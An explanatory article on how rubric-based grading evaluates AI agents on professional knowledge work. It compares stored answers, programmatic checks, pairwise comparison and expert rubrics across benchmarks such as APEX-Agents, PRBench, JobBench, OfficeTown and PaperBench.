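# How rubric-based grading measures AI agents on professional knowledge work

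## What rubric-based grading is and why professional work calls for it

Rubric-based grading means marking open-ended work against a written list of requirements. Teachers have long used it for essays, and AI developers now use it to test whether their systems can do knowledge work, which is expert work, done largely at a computer, that produces information, such as a legal memo, a company valuation or a market study. An expert writes a task and a rubric for it. Each entry in the rubric, called a criterion, is a short statement that is either true or false of the finished work. A language model, called the judge, then checks whether the work meets each criterion, and a simple calculation turns the verdicts into a score.

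The systems being tested are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, spreadsheets and code. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to supply the tools, the standing instructions and the limits on how long the model may run.

### One task from prompt to score

APEX-Agents is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells the datasets they write. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A later version, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 240. One of the shortest tasks concerns Kenvue, a consumer-health company. The prompt is a request for Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the implied share price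 in a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in the annual financials dated December 23, 2025.

The valuation model is a discounted cash flow model. It forecasts the cash that the company will produce, converts that cash into today's money, and works out what one share ought to be worth if the forecast holds. That is the implied share price, and it can differ a good deal from the price on the stock exchange. Diluted earnings per share are the year's profit divided by the number of shares, including shares that stock options and similar promises could still create. The answer is then

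P/E ratio = implied share price ÷ diluted earnings per share

The arithmetic is a single division, and most of the work is finding the right two numbers. The agent starts inside a simulated project, which Vidgen and colleagues call a world, with email, chat, documents and spreadsheets but no web search. The banking worlds hold 172 files on average. The agent has to find the model, read the implied price rather than the market price, find the accounts with the right date, and take the diluted figure rather than the basic one. A mistake in any of these steps still produces a plausible ratio.

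The harness runs the agent in a loop in which it looks at the current state, reasons about what to do next, and calls a tool. Under the same standing instructions, every agent must calculate with unrounded values unless the task specifies otherwise, and may not ask anyone for clarification. An agent that goes past 250 steps fails the task. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and tool calls, and the deliverable is what it hands in at the end, in this case a one-line reply. The deliverable is a message of this kind for 422 of the 480 tasks. For the other 58, the agent has to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

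The rubric for the Kenvue task has one criterion, that the reply states the correct ratio. The criterion includes the number, which matches the gold output, an expert's own correct answer to the task. The experts graded each gold output against its rubric to check that the two agreed. To grade an agent's work, the judge receives the prompt, the deliverable, a log of the agent's changes to the world, and the criterion. It returns "Met" or "Not met" with a short explanation.

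With one criterion, the score is all or nothing. If there were four, an agent that met three would meet 75% of the criteria but still not pass, and APEX-Agents reports both kinds of figure. The judge never receives the trajectory, so an agent that read the wrong cells and got the right ratio by luck would pass, while one that did everything properly but mistyped the last digit would get no credit.

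### Why one stored answer is not enough

The Kenvue task hardly needs a rubric, because a short program could pick the number out of the reply and compare it with the stored one. Of the benchmark's 480 tasks, 92 have a single criterion and 79 have two, so grading more than a third of them is close to using an ordinary answer key. These tasks can still be hard, since an agent may have to update many intermediate figures to arrive at one value, as Vidgen and colleagues point out. But the case for rubrics has to come from other kinds of work.

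Suppose a client asks whether a newly announced tariff lets a supplier invoke force majeure, the clause that excuses a party from performing after events outside its control. Two good lawyers could answer in memos that share no sentences. A program that graded one memo by matching its text against the other would mark it wrong. Similarly, two financial analysts can arrange their sheets and name their rows differently, use very different formulas, and still reach the same valuation.

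Such work can also be good in some respects and bad in others. The memo might reach the right conclusion from the wrong clause, or cite the right clause and misread the threshold in it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main argument for using rubrics to test agents, because their outputs are long and one overall score easily hides a critical error.

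Comparison with a single reference has gone wrong in practice. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, grades its tasks. In one task, the agent must fill in a checklist that draws on ten files, which requires searching a mailbox and picking out the genuine approval letter from several false ones. The grader makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a state-of-the-art model has a 0 on this task while two weaker models have a 1. In another task, the agent must schedule a meeting, and an agent that does so by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in timing or format, gets the same zero as an agent that never tried. Shi and colleagues work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in better graders, and two tasks are weak evidence of how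 common the problem is. But any comparison with one stored file treats every difference as an error, including differences no professional would care about.

### Programmatic checks

An alternative to comparing whole answers is to test particular properties of the work. A programmatic check is a small program that opens the deliverable and tests, for example, whether two totals match. The largest attempt to grade professional work this way is Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han et al., June 2026), which launched with 1,490 task instances from 55 fields, including finance, manufacturing, radiology and animation.

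A machining task shows how far a program can go. The agent has to produce the path that a cutting tool will follow to make a part. The grader first tests whether the tool would collide with anything. A collision gives a score of zero whatever else is right, which makes this a hard gate. If the path is safe, the grader simulates the cut, samples 10,000 points on the resulting surface and measures how far they lie from a reference shape that the agent cannot open:

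score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

A part with 80% of its points inside the tighter limit and all of them inside the looser one scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. The program measures only the finished part, so agents can use different methods and still get full marks. This kind of check therefore avoids the problem with stored answers when what matters can be measured.

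In December 2026, the best agent on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* fully passed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, with a mean score of 77.4%. That agent was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in a harness named ALE-Claw. The best full-pass rate in the June paper, on an earlier set of tasks, was 24.0%. These scores depend on the harness as well as the model. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 fully passed 13.2% of tasks in the Claude Code harness and 20.4% in Cursor.

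Sun and colleagues avoid model judges wherever they can, for good reasons. Judge models change from one release to the next, which could change the agents' ranking even if their work stayed the same. A loose question, such as whether a result looks right, cannot distinguish nearly correct work from correct work. Anyone can also rerun a program on saved work at no cost. By their count, code alone grades 93.2% of the published task workflows. For the remaining 6.8%, which are mostly images, video and similar media, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about what is visible, and code adds up the answers.

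Sun and colleagues reject or redesign a proposed task if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, which limits the choice of tasks. They exclude "Design a role-playing game with monsters" because there is nothing to check the result against, but they accept rebuilding an existing game. Much professional work is closer to the excluded task. A recommendation to a board, for example, has no reference version to compare it with. Only 2 of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1 are in law, and the one Snorkel AI gives as a sample asks the agent to compute fees from a billing register, which is unusually close to arithmetic for legal work.

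Within a task, a program also tests only what its author thought of. Shi and colleagues describe how this causes checks to fail valid work that took an unexpected route and to miss any fault that nobody wrote a check for. For example, a program may confirm that the totals in a report match without checking whether the paragraph beneath them makes sense.

### Comparison with an expert's work

In pairwise comparison, a grader judges which of two pieces of work on the same task is better. If one is by a professional and the other by an agent, the result is easy to interpret as the share of tasks on which the agent's work is at least as good. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of paid professional work, rely on human graders for this kind of judgement.

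The great advantage of this comparison is that nobody has to define good work in advance. A grader can object to the tone of a letter, a risk missing from a memo, or a chart unfit to show a client, even if nobody would have thought to list those faults. But the verdict alone does not identify the fault, and it depends on how good the professional's piece happened to be. If humans do the grading, each new agent also takes hours of expert time. And a grader choosing between two polished spreadsheets may well not recompute either, and so can miss a wrong figure several sheets deep that a simple check would have caught.

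### What a rubric adds

With a rubric, the expert makes most of the judgements before the test, deciding once what the work must contain. A model can then act as judge and apply that decision to any number of agents. Because the judge reads for meaning, the lawyer's memo can take any form as long as it says what the criteria require, and any unmet criterion shows what is missing. Shi and colleagues credit judges with covering layout, reasoning and nuance, which are hard to test in code, and with giving partial credit naturally. They also note that judges are expensive, can give the same work different verdicts, have trouble with some file types, and tend to give credit for things they could not verify.

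Rubrics, like programs, don't score anything their author leaves out. A memo that cites a nonexistent case could still meet every criterion unless one of them rules that out. The rubrics in APEX-Agents are short, averaging 4.06 criteria per task, because Vidgen and colleagues include only what a task needs to count as complete. Full marks therefore show that the essentials are present, but a partner in the firm might still be unhappy with the document.

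In practice, people combine these methods. Scale AI's procedure starts with rubrics written by human experts, turns every criterion that a program can test accurately into a programmatic check, and leaves the rest to a judge. The narrow questions in Agents' Last Exam achieve a similar mix from the opposite direction. Choosing a grader for each criterion is probably better than choosing one for a whole benchmark.

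### From classrooms to language models

Educators distinguish two kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric describes several levels of overall quality, and the teacher assigns the whole essay to one of them. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each quality, such as argument, evidence, organisation and grammar. Holistic marking is quicker and can take into account how the parts work together. Analytic marking shows the student what to fix and lets two markers see where they disagree. Tests of AI agents have mostly used analytic rubrics, with a yes or no for each criterion instead of a scale. Peng and colleagues defend the yes-or-no form by arguing that people can label such criteria reproducibly, whereas a scale needs far more subjective calibration.

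By one account, the first criteria for language models covered surface rules such as format and keywords. As the models wrote longer texts, researchers began to verify individual facts and then to write criteria in ordinary language. Two early large examples came from OpenAI in 2025: HealthBench, which grades replies in health conversations against criteria from physicians, and PaperBench, which grades attempts to replicate machine-learning papers. In September of that year, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) applied the method to the work of investment banking associates, management consultants, associates at large law firms and primary care physicians. Its tasks would take an expert one to eight hours, and a panel of judge models graded the answers. APEX supplied the evidence with each prompt, but APEX-Agents, in January 2026, required the agent to find it among a project's files.

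## How experts build the tasks and write the rubrics

For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had professionals carry out each project before writing the test tasks, so that there would be project files for an agent to search. They recruited 256 experts through Mercor, with a median of 11 years' experience. The group included former McKinsey and BCG consultants, investment bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and corporate lawyers from Disney and other large companies.

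### From a role-played project to a set of tasks

Each project started from a scenario that drew on the experts' own past work. In one, consultants from an invented firm, NorthPoint Strategy Partners, help PureLife Wellness plan a five-year expansion into new markets. The experts on a team took roles such as partner, associate or analyst, and one played the customer. Over 5 to 10 days they emailed each other, did the research, agreed on what to deliver, and revised their spreadsheets, reports and slides until the files were ready for a customer.

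Each world is made up of files the experts left behind. There are 33 worlds, 10 in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law, with an average of 166 files each. In 22 of them, every company is fictional. The other 11, including the one used for the Kenvue task, involve real companies. Agents have no web search, which keeps the test repeatable, so each world has to contain every file its tasks need.

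Having a team work together for a week is a slow way to make test files, but it probably makes them more realistic. The team is likely to leave behind old drafts, assumptions that someone changed in a chat message, and figures that appear in several places. Someone who wrote the task first would be tempted to supply only the files needed to answer it.

Once a world was complete, the experts wrote its tasks, drawing on a survey of how professionals spend their working time. Each world has between 8 and 20 tasks, and each profession has 160. The tasks lean towards questions whose answers an expert can write down in advance. Of the banking tasks, 42 involve discounted cash flow models like Kenvue's. The law tasks include 47 on legal research, 30 on contract review and 6 on drafting motions. Only 5 of the consulting tasks require strategy recommendations.

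The tasks also require less than the projects did. The teams produced reports, models and slide decks, but most tasks require only a message, and just 6 of the 480 involve a presentation. Messages are easier to grade because the judge doesn't have to find a figure among several tabs or pages, but they give little evidence of whether an agent can lay out a document a client could use.

Each prompt comes with a gold output, a rubric, and labels for the kind of work and the time it should take. The rubrics have between 1 and 10 criteria. Banking tasks average 2.93 criteria, because more of them have a single number as the answer, while law tasks average 4.57 and consulting tasks 4.68. Every criterion is a must-have and has a grading target, which specifies the type of output to grade, such as a reply or an edited spreadsheet. The experts both wrote and reviewed tasks, and each task went through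 several rounds of review.

### Checking the tasks by doing them

Reviewers who see a task alongside its answer can easily miss an unclear prompt or a missing file. Vidgen and colleagues therefore ran a baselining study, in which experts did 96 of the tasks, a fifth of the total, from scratch. None had written or reviewed the tasks they were given. The study tested whether the tasks were feasible, the rubrics fair, and the time estimates accurate.

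Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or labels in 10% of the 96 tasks. They fixed these problems and applied the same fixes to the rest of the dataset. That should work for recurring problems, such as prompts that omit a rounding instruction, but it can't catch a wrong number in one gold output. Nobody outside the writing and review process attempted the other 384 tasks. If those had problems at the same rate, about 38 were affected before the fixes, and Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of those the fixes corrected.

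The experts who did the 96 tasks took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours the task writers had estimated. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but that figure matches a comparison with 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. For the 96 tasks, the gap is 0.33 hours, or 24%. The study does not report how many of the criteria these experts met, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' scores.

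GDPval's tasks, which average 6.7 hours, are short compared with those in some other benchmarks. The tasks in *DAYJOB*, published in October 2026, would take a professional an average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance, by their creators' estimates. If those estimates were too high by the same 24%, the true averages would still be about 11 and 13 hours. The creators put the median healthcare task at 5 to 10 hours, but they put 32% of the healthcare tasks at 20 hours or more, which raises the average.

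### What makes a criterion gradable

The experts who write a rubric know the project, but the judge that applies it sees little more than the prompt, the deliverable and the criterion. A good criterion therefore has to contain everything the judge needs to reach a verdict. Several groups have published rules for writing such criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,100 finance and law questions put to chat assistants, and *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 130 agent tasks from 35 occupations. Both require each criterion to be self-contained, to have a yes-or-no answer, and to be objective enough for different readers to agree on that answer. *PRBench* also requires each criterion to test only one thing.

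The force majeure memo can show what these rules do. Suppose the contract excuses the supplier only if a government measure raises its total costs by more than 20%. The new tariff adds 30% to the price of a component that makes up 40% of those costs. Total costs therefore rise by 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, and the clause doesn't apply. An expert in a hurry might write this criterion:

> The memo correctly analyses the force majeure clause and gives sound advice.

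The judge doesn't have the contract, so it can't tell whether the analysis is correct. The criterion also combines two requirements, and a memo could meet one without the other. "Sound" is a matter of opinion. A better version would replace the one criterion with three:

- The memo states that the clause applies only if a government measure raises the supplier's total costs by more than 20%.
- The memo states that the tariff raises the supplier's total costs by 12%.
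- The memo concludes that the supplier cannot invoke the clause.

Each of these criteria has one condition and a fixed reference, and a judge that has never seen the contract can apply it. The verdicts also help locate a mistake. An agent that compares the 30% tariff directly with the 20% threshold would meet the first criterion and fail the other two. If the rubric had only the last criterion, an agent could get full marks by guessing.

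Numbers often need a tolerance as well. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial agents, gives the example of a Brinson attribution, which divides the difference between a fund's return and its benchmark's among the manager's decisions. The criterion requires the parts to add up to within 0.3 percentage points of the total. Without that tolerance, a judge would have to decide whether a small rounding difference matters. Wang and colleagues aim for criteria on which two independent graders would agree at least 90% of the time. In JobBench, Li and colleagues found that ambiguity was the main reason different judge models disagreed about the same answer.

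The rules are harder to follow when criteria depend on one another. Akyürek and colleagues don't want a model to lose marks twice for the same mistake, but in the memo above, one wrong percentage makes the agent fail two criteria. Removing the conclusion from the rubric would solve this, but the client asked for the conclusion. Wang and colleagues have two aims that are hard to combine. They want the criteria in a rubric to be as uncorrelated as possible, but they also want some criteria to depend on earlier steps, so that an agent can't get credit for a result without the reasoning behind it. Li and colleagues accept the dependence and group their criteria into chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it.

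It is also unclear how much a single criterion should cover. A sample question in PRBench asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. One criterion, worth the maximum of 10 points, requires the answer to state all four steps to take after an early warning, so an answer with only three gets none of those points. Wang and colleagues allow criteria with graded marks, such as one point for each of four risk measures that a report lists. They argue that splitting everything into single facts would produce rubrics of more than 1,000 items for complex financial work.

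All these examples reward something the work should contain. PRBench also has negative criteria, which take marks away. One deducts marks for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which covers corporate spin-offs, in answer to a question where that section is irrelevant. If a rubric has no negative criteria, a long answer can include irrelevant or harmful advice and lose no marks. But to write negative criteria, the expert has to predict which bad advice a model will give.

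### Who writes the criteria

The 182 experts behind PRBench wrote their own criteria, and those in law all had a law degree. A second expert edited each rubric, an automated check tested whether it followed the rules, and an independent expert then marked each criterion as justified or not. The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

Writing this many criteria by hand is expensive, so newer benchmarks give more of the work to models. For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft each rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer, and experts then revised the draft. For *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) also used models to generate the assignments behind the tasks. Language models staffed simulated companies, where they held meetings, delegated work and reviewed the results. The researchers turned some of the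 resulting assignments into test tasks, and a model drafted the criteria from each task and its files.

Seventy-one human experts then reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. They also ranked each criterion by how serious a failure would be. A critical failure makes the work unusable, and a major one substantially affects its purpose. Critical, major, minor and optional criteria have scoring weights of 25, 13, 7 and 3. The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Experts had given feedback on 394 of these tasks, but Wei and colleagues then made further changes to tasks and rubrics without another human review.

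Editing a draft is quicker than starting from nothing, but it may make some faults harder to see. It takes a reviewer more effort to notice that a list lacks a requirement any experienced accountant would expect than to judge whether each criterion on it is right. Wei and colleagues asked their reviewers to identify missing requirements, which should reduce this problem.

For FinProBench, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud looked for those unstated requirements in real work. They collected 1,723 public documents, such as research reports and compliance analyses, by practitioners in 57 financial occupations in China. A model listed the structure, methods and conventions of each occupation's documents. The researchers kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents, and a model turned these into criteria. For example, analysts' reports for investors always include a section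 on risks, though a client's request would rarely mention it. About 65% of the criteria for a new task come directly from the occupation's general list. The researchers estimate that this reduces the time to build a rubric from about 4 hours to 35 minutes.

To test the method, they extracted standards from other documents of the same kinds and measured how many of these standards each rubric covered. For the 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone covered 89.2% of the standards, and rubrics from real documents covered 90.7%. For the other 27 occupations, which rely on regulatory formats or documents internal to institutions, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. Rubrics written from the prompt alone therefore seem to cover most conventions of an ordinary research report but miss more of those in a specialised filing.

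This comparison favours rubrics drawn from documents, because the standards used to test them also came from documents. It also doesn't show whether a criterion reflects a professional standard or just a habit. If most reports in an occupation include a boilerplate paragraph, the method will produce a criterion that requires one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners checked the criteria.

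*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on each of its 400 tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science. Li and colleagues describe the price as the hours a senior expert would need, multiplied by the market wage. This lets a reader express an agent's results in money. If the hours are estimates, however, the prices could be too high by as much as the time estimates in APEX-Agents were. The rubrics cover factual accuracy, logical coherence, practical feasibility and compliance with professional rules. In the published dataset, Humanlaya Data Lab's *OneMillion-Bench*, a sample question on organic chemistry has 18 criteria, each with a weight and a label such as "Factual Information".

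| Benchmark | Described by | Tasks | Criteria per task | How the criteria differ in importance | Main feature of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues | 480 | 1 to 10, mean 4.06 | All are must-haves | Experts carry out the project before writing tasks |
| PRBench | Akyürek and colleagues | 1,100 | 10 to 30, mean 17.6 | Weights from −10 to +10 | 19,356 expert criteria, some of them penalties |
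| JobBench | Li and colleagues | 130 | Mean 35.6 | Each chain has a weight | Criteria earn credit in chains |
| $OneMillion-Bench | Yang and colleagues | 400 | 18 in a published sample | Each criterion has a weight | Each task has a price |
| OfficeTown | Wei and colleagues | 406 | Mean 11.9 | Four levels of severity | A model drafts the criteria and 71 experts review them |
| FinProBench | Wang and colleagues | 20 | 38 to 49, median 43 | Weights of 1, 2, 3 or 5, plus penalties | Models derive the criteria from real documents |

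### Short and long rubrics

The average rubric in JobBench is almost nine times as long as the average in APEX-Agents. The difference comes partly from the tasks, since a research report has more to check than a price-to-earnings ratio, and partly from a choice about what to measure.

A short list of must-haves gives a pass a clear meaning, because an expert has decided in advance that meeting all four criteria is enough for the task to count as complete. A short rubric is also easier to check and less likely to contain errors. Suppose each criterion has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A rubric with 4 criteria then has a 92% chance of containing no errors, while one with 36 has a 48% chance. Grading takes less work too. Vidgen and colleagues needed about 125,000 verdicts for 30,720 runs, and would have needed about 1.1 million with rubrics as long as those in JobBench.

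A long rubric gives much more information about the work than a short one. One OfficeTown task involves bookkeeping at a company called Riverbend. Its records disagree in three places, over customer deposits, card payments and vendor credits, and the agent has to produce spreadsheets that account for the differences, which total $1,117.50. A single criterion could check that total, but an agent might reach it by inventing an explanation for the $42.50 card difference, for which the settlement records are missing. The actual rubric has 13 criteria. They cover the numbers, the basis for each proposed correction and whether another person could use the workbook, all of which would matter to an accountant.

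When a rubric has many criteria, though, it becomes unclear what full marks mean. Wang and colleagues derived general rubrics for each occupation from one set of documents, then used them to grade other documents by real practitioners. The practitioners' work averaged 73.7 out of 100, only slightly above the best agent's 70.3. Their lost marks are expected, because a feature needs to appear in only 60% of documents to become a criterion, so an ordinary document may lack several. A long rubric built this way combines the habits of many authors into an ideal that no client has required in full.

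Weights are meant to stop minor criteria from outweighing important ones, but setting them requires another judgement. Akyürek and colleagues have experts choose one of six levels of importance before they pick a number, which should make the numbers more consistent. In OfficeTown, the severity ranking matters less than its four levels suggest, because 98% of the final criteria are critical or major and only 8 out of 4,836 are optional. The candidate tasks had about 31 criteria each, and the final ones have about 12. Wei and colleagues started with long, model-written lists and ended up with rubrics much closer to the must-have criteria in APEX-Agents.

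### Choosing tasks that models fail

Benchmark builders usually try out current models before they settle on the tasks. Experts writing tasks for APEX-Agents could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro on a draft and revise it based on the output, which Vidgen and colleagues call adversarial iteration. Wei and colleagues used results from several models to choose both tasks and criteria for OfficeTown. For *Xpertbench*, the Seed team explicitly selected for difficulty by telling experts to write tasks with a low expected pass rate and then keeping the submissions that were difficult for the best models.

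Experts spend hours on each task, and a test on which every agent scores 95% can't show which agent is better or whether the next one has improved. Looking at agents' real outputs can also reveal that a prompt is ambiguous or that a criterion would reject a good answer.

Selecting tasks for difficulty changes what a score means. Suppose experts draft 1,000 ordinary tasks from their work, and an agent completes 700 of them. To make the test harder, the experts keep all 300 failures and only 100 of the successes. The same agent now scores 25%, which is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed at that profession's ordinary tasks.

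PRBench gives a real example of the size of this effect. Akyürek and colleagues ranked the tasks by the average score of the 20 models they tested and put the harder half into a "Hard" set. In 2025, the best score was 0.51 on all the finance tasks and 0.39 on the Hard set. In law, it fell from 0.50 to 0.37. The paper's abstract gives only the Hard-set scores.

Selection may also affect the ranking of agents. If experts revise a task until a particular model fails, they target weaknesses that other models may not share. The three models that experts could use while writing APEX-Agents all scored about 18% on the finished benchmark in January 2026. The two models that scored higher, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't among those three. That pattern fits a selection effect, but the two models may simply have been better at the work, and Grok 4, which wasn't among the three either, scored lower.

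The Seed team wanted its tasks to be difficult, typical of each profession, and frequent in practice. Difficulty conflicts more with the other two aims as models improve. Once a model can handle a standard contract review, a task writer who needs the model to fail has to look for an unusual clause or add a hidden complication. The resulting task may still be realistic, but it no longer represents what lawyers do on most days.

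Selection also favours broken tasks. If the gold output is wrong, every agent that works correctly will fail, and the task will look usefully difficult. If 50 of the 1,000 drafts above have this fault, all 50 will be among the 300 failures, and their share will rise from 5% of the drafts to 12.5% of the 400 tasks that remain.

Li and colleagues guard against this by running several agents on each JobBench task a number of times and pooling the results. They keep a task only if the agents together earned credit for more than 90% of its rubric. This removes most criteria that nobody could meet, but it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for every current agent. An expert who attempts a task can tell whether its criteria are impossible to meet or just beyond current agents. At the pace of the baselining study, having experts attempt the remaining 384 tasks in APEX-Agents would have taken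 about 530 hours.

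## Giving credit for steps as well as results

The criteria for the force majeure memo give credit for intermediate results, such as the 20% threshold, as well as for the conclusion. People call this step-level grading, but these are still outcome criteria because the judge looks only at the deliverable, including any intermediate results visible in it.

Step-level grading can also mean checking what the agent did along the way. A process criterion might require the agent to open the signed contract rather than a draft, or to ask a colleague about an ambiguous term. Graders can find evidence of these steps in the trajectory, but it may not appear in the memo.

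An intermediate result in a deliverable is weak evidence of how the agent produced it. An agent that reports a 12% cost increase in a memo may have calculated it, copied it from an email or guessed. An agent can also take the right step without mentioning it. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks, one of which was to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, their only fault was not naming the required sources. Koc and colleagues point out that these counts don't show which files an agent read. The criterion tests whether the answer cites a file, which is useful to the reader, but it doesn't test the agent's research.

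### Weighted checkpoints in TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) grades agents on both their steps and their results. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company with internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat, where language models play the agent's colleagues. Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. Most of the graders are small programs that inspect either the state of the company's systems or the agent's trajectory, and 51 tasks also use a model as judge.

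In one task, the agent has to complete a section of a US tax form. It earns 5 points for the result if all 16 answers are correct, and 3 points for the step of contacting the right finance director about two ambiguous questions.

The score for a task combines partial credit with a large bonus for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

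Xu and colleagues work through an example in which the agent manages a sprint, a fixed period of work on a software project:

| Checkpoint | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code and run a script that measures test coverage | 1 | 2 |
| Write and share a summary report | 0 | 2 |
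| Revise the report after feedback from the project manager | 0 | 1 |

The agent has 4 of the 8 points, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 25%. It would score 44% with 7 points and 100% with all 8, so the last point earned adds more to the score than the first seven combined.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged a score of 39.3%. The completed tasks account for 30.3 percentage points of that average, which leaves 9.0 for the other 69.7% of tasks. Because points on unfinished tasks count for half, the agent must have earned about 26% of the available points on those tasks, so most of its failures were probably not near misses.

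### A tree of requirements in PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code and running the experiments. Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This requirement is split into smaller and smaller ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves.

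The judge marks only the leaves, each as a pass or a fail. Every other requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Here is a small invented tree for a paper with a main experiment and an ablation, which is a repeat of the experiment with one component removed:

- Main experiment (weight 2)
  - The code implements the method (weight 1): pass
  - The code ran (weight 1): pass
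  - The results match the paper's (weight 2): fail
- Ablation (weight 1)
  - The code removes the component (weight 1): pass
  - The code ran (weight 1): fail
  - The results match the paper's (weight 2): fail

The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%, and the ablation scores (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 25%. The whole submission scores (2 × 50% + 1 × 25%) ÷ 3, or about 42%.

The agent in this example gets 42% without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues considered grading only the leaves that compare results, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added credit for writing and running the code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. In April 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%.

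The leaves about code resemble method marks in a mathematics exam. They are still outcome criteria, because the judge reads the agent's submitted code, not its trajectory. This works well for programming, where the method is part of the deliverable, but not for a task where the agent replies with only a price-to-earnings ratio, because that reply contains no method to mark.

### All-or-nothing chains in JobBench

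In JobBench, an agent that gets one step wrong can lose credit for steps it got right. The criteria are grouped into weighted chains, and the agent earns credit for a chain only if its work meets every criterion in it. Li and colleagues tie each criterion to a fixed number, a specific reasoning step or a documented professional judgement. The task score is the total weight of the completed chains divided by the total weight of all the chains.

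In one task, the agent plays a reporter preparing a story about lead in Connecticut's drinking water. The rubric has eight chains worth 60 points in total. One chain, worth 8 points, requires a spreadsheet that gives the percentage change in lead levels for five water systems and flags readings above two thresholds. An agent that calculates all five changes correctly but forgets the flags gets none of the 8 points. If the rest of its work is perfect, it scores 52 of 60 points, or 87%. An agent that misses one criterion in every chain scores zero, although it may have met about two-thirds of the criteria.

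This severity is deliberate, because Li and colleagues don't want an agent to get credit for finding the right fact through a wrong inference. But they allow different methods. In the lead chain, an agent can compare yearly averages instead of single monitoring periods, as long as the spreadsheet states the method and the arithmetic is correct.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness had the best score on JobBench's main set of 65 tasks, at 45.9%. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 42.7%, and no agent outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the other 65 tasks, which involve fewer conflicts between sources and no web search. All these figures are shares of chain weight, and they would be higher if each criterion earned credit separately.

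### Separate process and completion rubrics in SkillForgeBench

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind JobBench, gave each of the 842 tasks in *SkillForgeBench* two rubrics. The completion rubric covers the files the agent leaves behind, and the process rubric covers its trajectory. Each task comes from a skill, a set of written instructions for an agent on how to do a kind of work.

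One task asks for an analysis of the world's nickel supply, including how much of it Indonesia controls. Its 10 completion criteria include calculating how concentrated the supply is and saying that the size of a possible quota cut is missing instead of inventing a figure. Its 7 process criteria include checking the headline shares before reporting them and testing the generated files before handing them in.

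For each rubric, Li, Zhou and colleagues calculate a loose score, the share of criteria met, and a strict score, which is 1 if the agent met all of them and 0 otherwise. These are the October 2026 averages for four of the eight models, with access to the skill:

| Model | Completion, loose | Process, loose | Completion, strict | Process, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 87.9% | 40.9% | 27.7% |
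| GLM-5.2 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.2% | 70.9% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 63.1% | 12.6% | 2.4% |

Opus 4.8 met a slightly larger share of the process criteria than of the completion criteria, but it met all the process criteria on far fewer tasks. Its process failures must have been spread across more tasks, with one or two on many of them. Process rubrics also tend to be a little longer, which makes it harder to meet every criterion, but length doesn't explain the whole gap. Among rubrics with exactly eight criteria, Opus 4.8's strict score was 38.2% for completion and 25.0% for process.

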